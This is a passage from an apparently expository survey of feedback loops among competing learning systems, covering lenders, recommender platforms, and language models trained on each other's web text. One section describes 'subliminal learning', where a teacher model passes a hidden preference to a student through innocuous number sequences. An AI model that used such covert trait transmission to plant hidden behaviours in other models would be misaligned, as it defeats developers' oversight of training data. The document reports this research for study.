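Wang, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic*, prove that one such market settles. Each borrower has a score, which is their chance of repaying. Each of two banks chooses between lenient terms, with a low cut-off score and a high interest rate, and strict terms, with a high cut-off and a low rate. Borrowers take the cheapest loan they qualify for. The bank's reward is 1 plus the interest rate if the borrower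 repays, and −1 otherwise.

Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Lenient terms have a cut-off of 0.5 and a rate of 30%, and strict terms have a rate of 10%. The table shows each bank's reward per 1,000 applicants for three possible strict cut-offs.

| Strict cut-off | Both lenient | Strict, rival lenient | Lenient, rival strict | Both strict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 181 | 236 | 76 | 118 | Both strict |
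| 0.75 | 181 | 209 | 109 | 105 | One of each |
| 0.80 | 181 | 178 | 149 | 89 | Both lenient |

Whatever its rival does, a bank earns more with strict terms in the first row and with lenient terms in the last. In the middle row, each bank earns more by doing the opposite of its rival, so either bank could end up as the strict one, depending on where they start.

Wang and colleagues assume that each bank updates its probability of offering lenient terms by *exponential weights* (essentially the multiplicative-weights rule). Each round, the bank multiplies its odds of offering lenient terms by e^(η × advantage), where η is the step size and the advantage is how much more it would earn from lenient terms than from the alternative, given the rival's current mix. In the middle row, lenient terms earn more only if the rival offers them less than one time in seven.

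Suppose the first bank starts at 50% lenient and the second at 49%. Both become stricter at first, because each faces a rival that is often lenient. But the first bank's rival is slightly stricter, so its odds of being lenient fall a little less. The ratio between the two banks' odds grows every round, until the first bank is always lenient and the second always strict. Any difference in their starting probabilities, however small, sends them to opposite terms. If they start with exactly the same probability, they stay the same and both settle at one in seven, provided the step size isn't too large.

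Each bank can also do best by matching its rival's terms, for example if the lenient rate is far above the strict one. If both banks start out favouring the same terms, they settle on them, so two identical markets with identical banks could end up with different terms depending on what the banks favoured at the start.

Wang and colleagues prove that the banks' round-by-round choices settle, whereas the usual no-regret guarantee covers only averages over time. The result excludes a few special starting points and requires both banks to use the same step size. It also covers only two options per bank, so it doesn't show what happens when banks can keep undercutting each other by a tenth of a point. A related abstract, *Game Dynamics in Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, reports that choices also converge when the banks don't know the rewards, if each bank observes enough consumers in every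 round to estimate them.

That requirement could be hard to meet. Once the banks in the middle row have split, the strict bank lends only to people with scores above 0.75, and 87.5% of them repay. The lenient bank lends to those between 0.5 and 0.75, and 62.5% repay. Each bank would have to guess how the other's borrowers would behave if offered its own terms.

### Users who divide among services

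Competing services can end up with different users even if they start with the same learning method and no plan to specialise. *Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) simulated predictors that each began with a small random sample of data. Users arrived one at a time, and each user's data went only to the predictor they chose. A setting called α determined how well users could tell which predictor was right. At 0 they chose at random, while at 2 they were about seven times as likely to choose a given correct predictor as a given incorrect one.

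As α rose, the predictors specialised. On a dataset of five hand postures, four neural networks each became good at one or two postures and poor at the rest. Small differences in the first samples were enough to start this, because a predictor that was slightly better at one posture attracted more examples of it. In another dataset, one predictor came to specialise in men and another in women. The predictors became less accurate on the whole population than they would have been with the same amount of unfiltered data. A company that wanted to expand beyond its current users would therefore overestimate its predictor's accuracy if it relied on its own log.

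Users can still gain from specialisation if they find the right service. In one setting, users got the most accurate predictions with 16 competing predictors. Fewer predictors gave users less choice, while more predictors left each one with too little data.

Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, found that the *total risk* never rises as users switch services and services retrain, provided the two kinds of change take turns. Total risk is the average loss over all users, each measured on the service they use. It doesn't rise because users lower their average loss when they move to a service that suits them better while the models stay fixed, and a service lowers the average loss of its current users when it retrains while they stay put. One group's loss can still go up, because a service may retrain to suit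 newcomers at the expense of its existing users.

An example adapted from theirs shows that the total loss can stop falling before it reaches its minimum. Suppose 40% of users like 10-minute videos, 40% like 20-minute videos and 20% like 40-minute videos. Two services each choose one length, and a user's loss is the squared difference between the length their service chose and the length they like.

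| Which users share a service | Lengths offered | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Those who like 20 and 40 minutes | 10 and 26.7 minutes | 53 |
| Those who like 10 and 20 minutes | 15 and 40 minutes | 20 |

Both outcomes are stable. In the first row, people who like 20-minute videos are 6.7 minutes from what their service offers and would be 10 minutes away at the other, so they stay. No user or service has a reason to move first towards the second row. People who like 10-minute videos would also be worse off in the second row, even though the average is much better.

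Dean and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, each group ends up entirely with one service in a stable outcome. An even split between identical services won't last, because any small difference between them attracts one group more than another. If one service splits into two, the total risk generally falls further, but in a simulation with 50 groups, some groups ended up worse off as services were added. The theory assumes that services have unlimited data, so it leaves out the harm from too many competitors that Ginart and colleagues found. It also assumes that a model changes which users a service has, but not how those users behave. On the two video platforms, where the schedules change how long people watch, the total risk could rise.

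In a simulation with California census data, six racial groups divided among three services that predicted commuting times. The split improved accuracy for some groups, but in many markets a division along racial lines would be a serious harm in itself, which the total risk doesn't measure.

### When better models leave users worse off

Better data or models can also reduce the variety that users depend on. In *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023), three companies each give every user a yes-or-no prediction, and the right answer is yes for 60% of users. Each user picks a company that predicts their answer correctly, choosing at random if several do. The companies compete for the largest share of users.

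Suppose first that the companies know nothing about individual users. The best single model predicts yes for everyone and is wrong 40% of the time. If all three companies used it, each would have a third of the users, but one that switched to predicting no would have 40%. So two companies predict yes, one predicts no, and every user can find a correct prediction.

Now suppose better data let the companies divide users into two types of equal size. The right answer is yes for 40% of the first type and 80% of the second. The best single model is now wrong only 30% of the time. The companies still offer both answers to the first type. For the second type, all three say yes, because a company that switched to no would win only 20% of those users instead of a third. The 20% of the second type for whom the right answer is no therefore get no correct prediction from any company. Users' average error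 across both types rises from zero to 10%.

With two possible answers, companies serve a minority only if its share is larger than one divided by the number of companies. This resembles the producers' choice between sports and travel videos. Six companies would serve the 20% minority, which would bring the error back to zero. In simulations with image classifiers, Jagadeesan and colleagues also found that a better underlying model sometimes left users with worse predictions. The result depends on whether users can tell which company is right for them. If they chose at random, they would benefit from the better models.

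### Forecasting a small change

To forecast one of these markets from the beginning, an analyst needs to know how customers or auctions pick a winner, where each company started and how its program learns. Few companies know all of this about their rivals. Bottou and colleagues propose a more modest forecast, which estimates how far a small change in the click model would move a market that has already settled.

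Active advertisers are assumed to have already tried slightly different bids and kept the best. If a slightly higher bid would bring an advertiser 10 more clicks and cost $12 more, a click must be worth about $1.20 to it, because otherwise it would have changed its bid. From these values, the search engine can calculate how every advertiser's best bid would shift after a small change in the scores.

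The search engine first has to measure how clicks and costs respond to bids. It can't secretly change the bids advertisers set, but it can randomly scale its own click estimates. Each ad's score is its bid times its click estimate, so scaling the estimate changes which ads appear just as changing the bid would, and the search engine can still base prices on the bids advertisers entered.

The filter affects this method too, because the search engine can't estimate what clicks are worth to advertisers that bid too low to appear, even though a change in the scores might bring them in. The method also requires a market that responds smoothly, unlike the one in the two-bank example. There, raising the strict cut-off from 0.75 to 0.79 would change neither bank's choice of terms, but raising it to 0.80 would make the strict bank switch to lenient ones.

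## Predicting what happens when language models learn from each other's text

A *language model* predicts the next word or piece of a word (a *token*) in a text, and writes by repeatedly choosing from its own predictions. Companies train these models largely on text from the web, where people also publish much of what the models write. A company can therefore collect much of what its rivals' models write, whereas a lender never sees how its rivals' borrowers behave. As more of the text on the web comes from earlier models, each company's next model depends more on other companies' models.

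One model's text can enter another's training data in three ways. The first is through web pages. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, reviewed companies' own descriptions of their training data. Early versions of GPT, Llama and PaLM used web collections such as Common Crawl. When companies train a successor, they tend to reuse the old data and add newer web text.

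Companies also deliberately train on model-written text. Microsoft's report on Phi-3 lists "synthetic LLM-generated data" among its sources, and the developers of Jamba say they relied heavily on synthetic data in fine-tuning, the later stage that teaches a model specific behaviour. The passages that Vu and colleagues quote don't name the models that wrote these data.

The third way is through users. Meta lists public Instagram and Facebook posts among Llama 4's training data. When someone asks a rival's model for a caption, edits it and posts it publicly on either site, Meta gets text that the rival's model partly wrote. Companies have published few details of their training data since 2023, so outsiders can't tell how much text arrives by each route.

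### How much of the web is machine-written

Three recent studies sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran them through programs that detect AI-written text. The largest, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), covers 5.1 million pages in all languages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, covers 490,000 English pages. The third study, by the company Graphite, covers only new articles, and Axios reports its results in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

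| Study | Pages | Share with AI-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, online in August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, online in August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, online in July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | As above, but published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 | Over one third |
| Graphite, reported by Axios | English articles published since early 2025 | About half |

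The best available estimate for new English text is therefore between a third and a half. Graphite's sample of 55,400 pages includes only articles and lists of at least 100 words, which may not be typical of everything people publish.

Detectors miss some AI-written pages and wrongly flag some human-written ones, and Visokay and colleagues corrected for both errors. For example, if a detector catches 80% of AI-written pages, wrongly flags 2% of the others, and flags 20% of all pages, the true share is (20 − 2)/(80 − 2), or about 23%. Visokay and colleagues estimated the false alarm rate from pages archived before 2022, when hardly any could have been machine-written, and the miss rate from texts of known origin. Bestvater and colleagues reported one detector's results without such a correction, and counted only pages with significant signs of AI authorship. These differences may explain part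 of the gap between 10% and 33% for English pages. The gap is much wider than the margin of error Visokay and colleagues give for their figure, which is less than one percentage point either way.

The share of AI-written text also depends on which pages a company collects. Visokay and colleagues found such text on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. They found it on 11.6% of pages from the sites with the best connections to other well-connected sites, and on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites. The overall share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from less than 5 points a year in the two years before.

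### What happens to a model that trains on its own output

Researchers first studied the loop with a single model. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues replaced all the training data in each generation with text from the previous model. The models gradually lost the rarer parts of the original data and then got worse in general, which researchers call *model collapse*. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a disease, and each generation trains on 1,000 texts from the previous model. The chance that none of those texts mentions the disease is 37%, and if none does, no later model can learn about it.

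Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed that models avoid collapse if developers keep the original data and add the generated text to it. A model that only estimates an average shows why. Suppose the first estimate, from real data, has an error variance of 1, and each model then generates a batch of the same size, centred on its own estimate. If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds 1 to the variance, so the tenth model has a variance of 10. If the batches accumulate, the nth batch is 1/n of the pool, so it adds only 1/n² to the variance. The total is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which reaches 1.55 in the tenth generation and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. According to Vu and colleagues, later researchers have claimed that the same limit applies to all models.

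*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses the loop in which models train on model output, as if each model had unlimited data and matched it perfectly. If λ is the share of each new training set that comes from the latest model, and the rest comes from people, the gap between the model's predictions and human text shrinks to λ times its size every round. Even with 90% synthetic data, a model that starts out wrong loses nine tenths of its error in 22 rounds. With only synthetic data, the error never changes. The progressive damage in model collapse therefore comes from finite samples and imperfect training, not from the loop alone.

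If developers also keep all the data from earlier rounds, random errors stop building up, but the first model's mistakes stay in the pool, so systematic error shrinks much more slowly. If 90% of each round's additions were synthetic and the starting pool were as large as one round's additions, the systematic error would take more than ten billion rounds to fall by nine tenths. At 24%, the current share of web pages with AI text, it would take about 23 rounds, compared with two if developers discarded the old data.

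### When several models share a pool of text

Vu and colleagues extended this work to several companies. In their framework, each company first trains on public human data that all of them share and private human data of its own. All the models then write new text, which goes into one public pool. In the next round, a share α of each company's training data comes from the pool, and the rest is its original human data. A second number, β, sets how much of the human data is private.

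They solved the case of linear regression exactly. The update has the form

next models = P × (best fits to the human data) + Q × (current models) + noise

The matrix Q plays the same role as the influence matrix. If the spectral radius of Q is below 1, the models' average error goes to zero and their variance settles at a fixed level. When the pooled text covers subjects in the same proportions as the companies' private data, this holds for any α below 1. If α is 1, the variance keeps growing, as it does for a single model whose data are replaced.

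Exchanging text can fill a gap in a model's knowledge. Suppose companies A and B each train a model, but only A has human data about chemistry. A model scores 1 if it has learned the subject fully and 0 if it knows nothing about it. Both models write equal amounts about chemistry. In each round, this pooled text makes up half of A's chemistry data and all of B's.

| Round | A's score | B's score |
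|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

B learns chemistry without training on A's private data. A gets worse at first because half the pool comes from B, which starts with no knowledge of chemistry, but A then recovers. The spectral radius is 0.75, so both models' distance from a perfect score shrinks by a quarter each round after the first.

Exchanging text also makes models more alike where there is no right answer. Suppose answers average 100 words in A's human data and 200 in B's, and each company takes half its training data from the shared pool. The pool averages 150 words, so A's next model writes 125 and B's writes 175. Later models stay at these lengths because the pool still averages 150. In general, if each company takes a share α of its data from the pool, exchange multiplies the difference between the models by 1 − α.

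The companies' shares of the pool determine how far each model moves toward the other. If A's model writes 80% of the pooled text, A settles at 110 words and B at 160, so B has moved four times as far as A. Real shares could be this uneven. Vu and colleagues cite a January 2025 market estimate of monthly users: 340 million for ChatGPT, 80 million for Google's Gemini, 11 million for Microsoft's Copilot and 2 million for Anthropic's Claude. If the amount of published text from each were proportional to its users, ChatGPT would have written nearly 80% of the total.

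### The experiments with OPT

To test the theory on language models, Vu and colleagues took three copies of OPT-350m, a small model from Facebook whose training data are public. They fine-tuned one copy on SciQ science exam questions, one on school mathematics problems and one on a second set of school science questions. Each copy then trained for 15 more generations, with 12,500 examples in each generation. The researchers ran the experiment with α and β each set to 0, 0.5 and 1, and repeated it with two models.

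The experiment measured each model's average loss per token on every task. A loss of 3 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 means about 14%. Without exchange, one model had a loss of about 3 on a task where the specialist's loss was about 2. Once the models trained on each other's text, the first model's loss fell to about 2. The models gained abilities they had lacked, but ended up performing almost identically on each task. In the theory, errors rise as α approaches 1. Small to moderate amounts of exchange can improve every model, most of all when much of the human data is private.

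Two features of the design probably made exchange look more useful than it is on the web. Each model wrote only in response to prompts from its own speciality, so the pool contained no science text by the mathematics model. In the chemistry example, the same arrangement would take B to a score of 1 in a single round, and A would lose nothing. The models also shared a base model, which may have made it easier for them to learn from each other. The design was harsher than reality in one respect, because all the new text was synthetic, whereas a fresh collection of web pages also includes new human writing.

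### How alike commercial models already are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers per model to each request. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists. The average similarity between different models' answers was 71% to 82%, depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, both described a line of phone cases with phrases such as "sleek, without compromising". Two models from the Chinese Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

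*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their reference point, and the similarity between those is naturally very low. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that responded to the same request but expressed clearly different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs still scored above 0.8, the main cut-off for a close match. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so answering the same question doesn't explain all of the similarity.

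They also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, an example that Jiang and colleagues had used. The models compared time to a river in 80.5% of their answers. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and answers on the topics became more diverse when the prompts were reworded to ask for variety. The less common ideas are therefore still in the models, unlike a disease that has dropped out of the training data. Neither study collected answers from people, many of whom might also have written about a river.

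### Exchange or common sources

Models could resemble each other without learning from each other's text, because their developers use much of the same human text and similar training methods. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines and contamination by synthetic text as possible causes, but couldn't test either because companies keep the details secret. The answer-length example shows why the final similarity alone can't distinguish these causes. In the second row of the table, half of each company's human data comes from a shared source that favours 150 words.

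| Human data | No exchange | Half the training data from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| All private | 100 and 200 words | 125 and 175 words |
| Half shared | 125 and 175 words | 137.5 and 162.5 words |

An analyst who sees one model write 125-word answers and another write 175-word answers can't tell whether the models share human data or learn from each other. A change at one company could reveal which. Suppose A's private data change to favour 140-word answers instead of 100-word ones. B's answers will gradually lengthen from 175 words to 185 if the models learn from each other, but stay at 175 if they only share human data.

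The experiments with OPT come close to such a test, because models with the same base and the same human data became more alike only when they also trained on each other's text. This shows that exchanging text can make models more alike, but Vu and colleagues leave open how much it has done so in commercial models. Some of the similarities may have other causes. People compared time to a river long before language models existed, so models could have learned the metaphor from any large collection of human text. The two models with the same motto also came from one company, which probably used similar data and methods for both.

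### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Text can also pass on traits that it doesn't mention, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called *subliminal learning*. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers then often named the same animal as its favourite. This generally happened only when the teacher and student came from the same base model. Their explanation is that when the two models start from the same parameters, training the student to imitate the teacher's output moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's.

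Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect also depends on the training method. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. A setting called *rank* determines how many parameters LoRA adds. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, the rate was 1% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512.

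When Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared. It also nearly disappeared when they removed the model's usual opening instructions during the test, with the rate at rank 32 falling from 50.4% to 12.9%. They found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish its fine-tuning method, so it's unclear whether the same limits apply to those models.

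These conditions make it unlikely that a new model trained from scratch on web pages would pick up hidden traits from a rival company's model. The risk is higher when several companies adapt the same open model with LoRA and train on each other's output. Filtering the text by subject would not remove the risk, because the numbers in these experiments looked harmless.

### How far the equilibrium theory applies

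A language model's loss is not convex in its parameters, so neither the usual guarantees for retraining nor Farina and Perdomo's result on stable mixtures applies. Hardt avoids this by describing a model by the probability it gives each possible next token. In those terms, the standard training loss has a single lowest point, where the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data. A model's influence on its successor is the share of the data that it wrote. Because this share can't exceed 1, the feedback can't diverge like the schedules of the two video platforms with stronger influences.

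That result holds only if models write text that is a fair sample of what they learned. Taori and Hashimoto (2023) found that feedback amplifies a bias much more when this condition fails. Suppose 60% of human texts about nurses use the word "she". A model that samples fairly also writes "she" 60% of the time, so training on its output leaves that share unchanged. A model that always picks the more common word writes "she" every time. If its texts make up 24% of the next training set, the share of "she" in that set rises to about 70%.

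Users can have a similar effect by choosing which drafts to publish. Suppose 20% of human-written posts are dramatic, and people who use a model ask for two drafts and post a dramatic one if they get it. If 24% of all posts come from models, and each new model samples fairly from all the posts, models eventually produce dramatic drafts 26% of the time. If half of all posts come from models, that figure is 45%. Each draft is still a fair sample, and the data are skewed only because people prefer dramatic drafts, so an analyst who studied only the models would miss the cause.

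Companies also rarely train new base models. Vu and colleagues list only four generations of Llama, compared with 15 in their experiment. The effects may still appear quickly. In the answer-length example, the models reach their final positions after one round, and B learns half of the chemistry in its first round. But the machine-written share of the web is also rising between generations, so the equilibrium moves before models can reach it. Analysts would do better to forecast the next generation or two from current data than to calculate where the process would end.

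The largest uncertainty is how companies select their data. Vu and colleagues note that watermarks in AI-written text are often easy to remove, and that rivals would have to share their detection methods to filter training data with them. Companies can still reduce the amount of machine-written text by choosing better sources, or increase it by generating their own. If two companies collected only pages like those on .edu sites, and a page with AI text counted as wholly machine-written, training on each other's text would narrow a 100-word difference between their models to 94 words. If they collected English pages at random, the difference would narrow to 67 words.

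## Steering the joint outcome

A company can weaken its rivals' influence on its language model without their consent by training it only on pages like those on .edu sites. A video platform can do something similar by adding data to its log from people its schedules never reached. Other ways of changing where a market settles need more cooperation or more authority: a platform can change what producers earn, competitors can agree on a common model, users can act together, and governments can impose legal duties.

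### Training partly on outside data

Suppose some users see no scheduled clips on either app and watch 1 minute of short video. If both platforms schedule w minutes and take a share α of their training data from these users, then

next w = (1 − α)(1 + 0.7w) + α = 1 + 0.7(1 − α)w

With a share of 2/7, the factor of 0.7 falls to 0.5 and both platforms settle at 2 minutes instead of 3.33. If only A uses this share, A settles at 2.26 minutes and B at 2.62, so B's schedule falls even though B hasn't changed its method.

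Outside data can also stop runaway growth. The table shows what happens when all the influences are 1.5 times as strong.

| Share of outside data | Factor per round | Where the schedules settle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | They keep growing |
| 5% | 0.9975 | 400 minutes |
| 10% | 0.945 | 18 minutes |
| 20% | 0.84 | 6.25 minutes |
| One third | 0.70 | 3.33 minutes |

Just under 5% outside data is enough to restore convergence, but the schedules would then settle far above any realistic limit. A company needs much more outside data to get a tolerable outcome than to get a stable one.

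Lee and Zrnic (2026) prove the general version for one learner in *Partially Performative Prediction*. If a share α of the data doesn't respond to the model, the factor by which retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point is itself multiplied by 1 − α. They have in mind people who ignore the model, or changes in the wider economy, but a company can also create such a share deliberately. If several learners all use the same share, every entry in the influence matrix is multiplied by 1 − α, and so is its spectral radius.

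The method works less well if the outside data drift. With a share of 2/7, a change of 1 minute in what unexposed users watch moves the settled schedules by 0.57 minutes. Lee and Zrnic used data on 30,000 people to simulate a lender, with some applicants adjusting their applications to suit the model. When the outside data stayed the same, using a larger share of outside data kept the lender's losses closer to those of the stable model. When Lee and Zrnic redrew the outside data at random every round, shrinking the share quickly worked better. An archive from before the first deployment wouldn't drift, but it would gradually go out of date.

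Finding unexposed users is harder when there are several learners. If A withholds its clips from some of its users, they can still watch B's. If each platform takes 2/7 of its data from people who see the other platform's clips but not its own, the schedules settle at 2.88 and 2.94 minutes instead of 2. At 1.5 times the influence, the platforms would need about 22% of such data to stop the growth, instead of just under 5%.

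Stability also makes the platforms' schedules fit worse. When both schedule 2 minutes, exposed users watch 2.4. If only A uses outside data, its schedule is 0.5 minutes below what its exposed users watch, while B's fits exactly. A platform that earns money from watching time would also lose some revenue, so it has little reason to be the first to use outside data.

### Choosing how fast to redeploy

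A company can also affect the outcome by choosing how fast it updates its model. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) compares a company that updates much more slowly than people react with one that updates much faster. When the company is slower, people adapt to a fixed model, so the company can choose its model with their reaction in mind. When it is faster, people learn that the model will soon change in response to what they do, and they choose their behaviour accordingly.

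In one of their examples, a lender and its applicants both do better when the lender updates its model quickly. Suppose applicants can inflate one feature of their applications by up to 2 units, and the model gives that feature a weight of 1 when nobody inflates it. If everyone inflates it by m units, the best weight falls to 1/(1 + m²), and applicants gain m/(1 + m²) in score. With a slow lender, applicants inflate the feature by the full 2 units, the weight falls to 0.2, and they gain 0.4. With a fast lender, they learn to inflate it by only 1 unit, which keeps the weight at 0.5 and gains them 0.5. The lender's avoidable loss also falls, from 0.40 to 0.25.

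This depends on applicants acting as a group. One applicant has almost no effect on the weight, so each would gain by inflating the feature by 2 units while the others held back. The model also lacks a constant term, which the lender could use to subtract an inflation that is the same for everyone. Zrnic and colleagues give a second example, in which only people who should be rejected inflate their features. They find that neither side does worse with a fast company, though in some settings the company's pace makes no difference.

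Updating slowly can make matters worse when a rival is retraining. This can happen with the two platforms that earn money from watching time. If A tests longer schedules over a few days, it measures their immediate effect on its own users, 0.2 minutes per minute scheduled, and settles at 5.83 minutes. If A waits for B to refit before judging each trial, it measures an effect of 0.53. A's loss is then about −0.03w² − 1.56w, where w is the visit length it schedules. This loss keeps falling as w rises, so A schedules the longest visit allowed. If the limit is 10 minutes, B's schedule rises to 7.78 minutes, compared with 5.00 when A tests quickly.

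### Learning the response first

A learner can steer the outcome by estimating how people respond to its models and then calculating which model is best given that response. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) studies this approach when the assumed form of the response is wrong. The learner deploys a range of models, fits a simple formula to the resulting data, and finds the model with the lowest predicted loss.

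Their example of a self-fulfilling forecast shows why a wrong formula can still help. Suppose the chance of an event is 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.3θ², where θ is the forecast, but the forecaster assumes a straight line, 0.5 + βθ. After trying forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, the forecaster estimates β as 0.325.

| Method | Forecast | Actual chance of the event | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
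| Retraining | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Straight-line formula | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.117 |
| True optimum | 1 | 0.90 | 0.100 |

The straight line achieves most of the possible improvement by making the event more likely, although the forecast is no longer accurate.

Lin and Zrnic prove that the extra loss comes partly from the formula having the wrong shape and partly from estimating its parameters. More data reduces only the second part, which shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so reducing it tenfold takes about 100 times as much data. For a method that assumes no formula, the comparable guarantee with five model parameters requires a million times as much data for the same reduction. But a learner with little idea of how people respond may pick a formula so wrong that more data barely helps.

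The estimate also goes out of date when a rival retrains. Suppose the platforms earn money from watching time, both schedule 3.33 minutes, and A correctly estimates its immediate effect as 0.2. A's best schedule is then 4.44 minutes if B stays at 3.33. But B refits to the longer viewing, which raises A's best schedule again, and A ends up at 5.83 minutes and B at 5.00. To predict this, A would have to estimate B's response as well as its own users' response.

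### Changing what producers earn

A platform can also steer the outcome because it decides how producers earn money. Under many pay schemes, total pay never falls when a producer makes a video that suits users better, even if those users already have plenty to watch. *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that this causes producers to crowd into popular topics.

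Suppose 11 of 20 users like a popular topic, each of the other nine likes a different niche, and ten producers each pick one topic. If all ten choose the popular topic and share its audience, each reaches 1.1 users on average. A producer who switched to a niche would reach only one user, so nobody switches. The nine niche users then get nothing they like. As such a market grows, the share of users served approaches one half. Yao and colleagues prove that the same problem affects every scheme with this feature that also meets some basic fairness conditions. If users pay attention to the top K recommendations, producers deliver at most about K/(K + 1) of the highest possible satisfaction. When users look at only one recommendation, the loss can therefore be close to half, even with the earlier guarantee by Yao and colleagues that users keep more than half of the best total.

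The proposed alternative pays a producer less when a user has other good options. In the simplest version, a producer earns only the amount by which its video beats the next-best one for each user. In the earlier market of 80 sports fans and 20 travel fans, two producers who were paid per view both made sports videos. Under the new rule, two equally good sports videos earn nothing, so one producer switches to travel videos and earns 20. The platform then serves all 100 users instead of 80.

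A producer's pay under this rule equals what its video adds to users' total satisfaction, so whenever a producer switches to earn more, the total rises by the same amount. If producers keep making such switches one at a time, they eventually settle, but total satisfaction may still be lower than it could be. Suppose there are 50 sports fans and 50 travel fans, and two producers each work in the topic they are worse at, where their videos are worth 0.6 to each fan instead of 1. Each producer earns 30. If one switched to its better topic, it would compete with the other and earn only 20, because its video would add just 0.4 for each of the 50 fans. Neither switches, so total satisfaction stays at 60, although it would be 100 if both did.

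The rule would also be hard to introduce. In a topic with thousands of similar producers, hardly anyone would earn anything, and a producer's income could collapse because a rival improved. Yao and colleagues found that rules of this type did better than common schemes in simulations, but they assume the platform can measure how well each video suits each user. If it measured clicks instead, it would pay producers whose clickbait drew more clicks than their rivals' clickbait.

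A platform can also influence producers through recommendations instead of money. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (2023) describes an algorithm that sets a separate standard for each producer and stops recommending any producer whose content falls below that standard for any user. Setting different standards encourages producers to specialise in different things. The algorithm works only if producers care enough about future recommendations, and a badly set standard could remove a good producer.

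### A live test on a short-video platform

Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, tested a milder intervention in practice. They assume that creators change their content in small steps and keep the changes that increase their reward. In a simulation with five creators and five users, two creators kept serving the user whose tastes were closest to everyone else's, and one stayed halfway between two other users without fully satisfying either. When the platform halved the reward for serving the central user, the creators spread out and served all five users.

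The general method gives each group of users a weight and repeatedly multiplies it by e^(−α × satisfaction), where α now sets the speed of adjustment. After rescaling, less satisfied groups have larger weights. The platform can use the weights to pay creators more for serving those groups, or to show their members a wider range of videos.

The live test, on one of the world's largest short-video platforms, used the second approach. Each of its two arms paired 3% of creators with 3% of users, and users saw only videos from their own arm. The platform normally matches each user with only the top 1% of new videos by predicted relevance. In the treated arm, it relaxed this cut-off for groups with larger weights, up to the top 90% for the largest weights.

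Over three weeks, likes per video shown rose by 1.13%, showings of new videos by 0.76%, and the number of topics each user watched by 0.71%. Likes rose by 1.36% among the smallest groups, which made up a quarter of the traffic, and by 0.43% among the largest.

Yao, Liao and colleagues suggest that many creators had begun to make videos for niche groups, but the results don't establish this. Users may have liked more videos simply because the platform showed them different ones. The number of popular creators active each day was 0.2% lower than in the control arm in the first week, then 0.24% and 0.48% higher in the next two weeks, which could be the start of a response. The researchers say that three weeks may have been too short to affect most creators. They also found a correlation of 0.2 between how much the platform showed videos on a topic and how many of those videos creators made,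 but a topic with more videos would naturally be shown more.

### Paying learning programs

When bidding or pricing programs could settle into any of several outcomes, a sponsor can pay them to move toward the one it prefers. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) shows how to do this when the sponsor can observe what each program does and the target is already a Nash equilibrium, so the programs would stay there without further payments.

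Suppose two platforms each choose a short or a long schedule. Each earns 3 if both choose short and 2 if both choose long. If they differ, the one with the short schedule earns 0 and the other earns 1. If both start with long schedules, they will stay there, because neither gains by switching alone.

A sponsor could promise 2 to any platform that schedules short while its rival schedules long, plus a bonus of 0.1 for scheduling short in any round. Against a long rival, short then earns 2.1 and long earns 2. Against a short rival, short earns 3.1 and long earns 1. Both programs therefore learn to schedule short, and the sponsor stops paying the 2. The sponsor needs to offer the bonus from the start because, without it, short and long would earn the same against a long rival and the programs might never switch.

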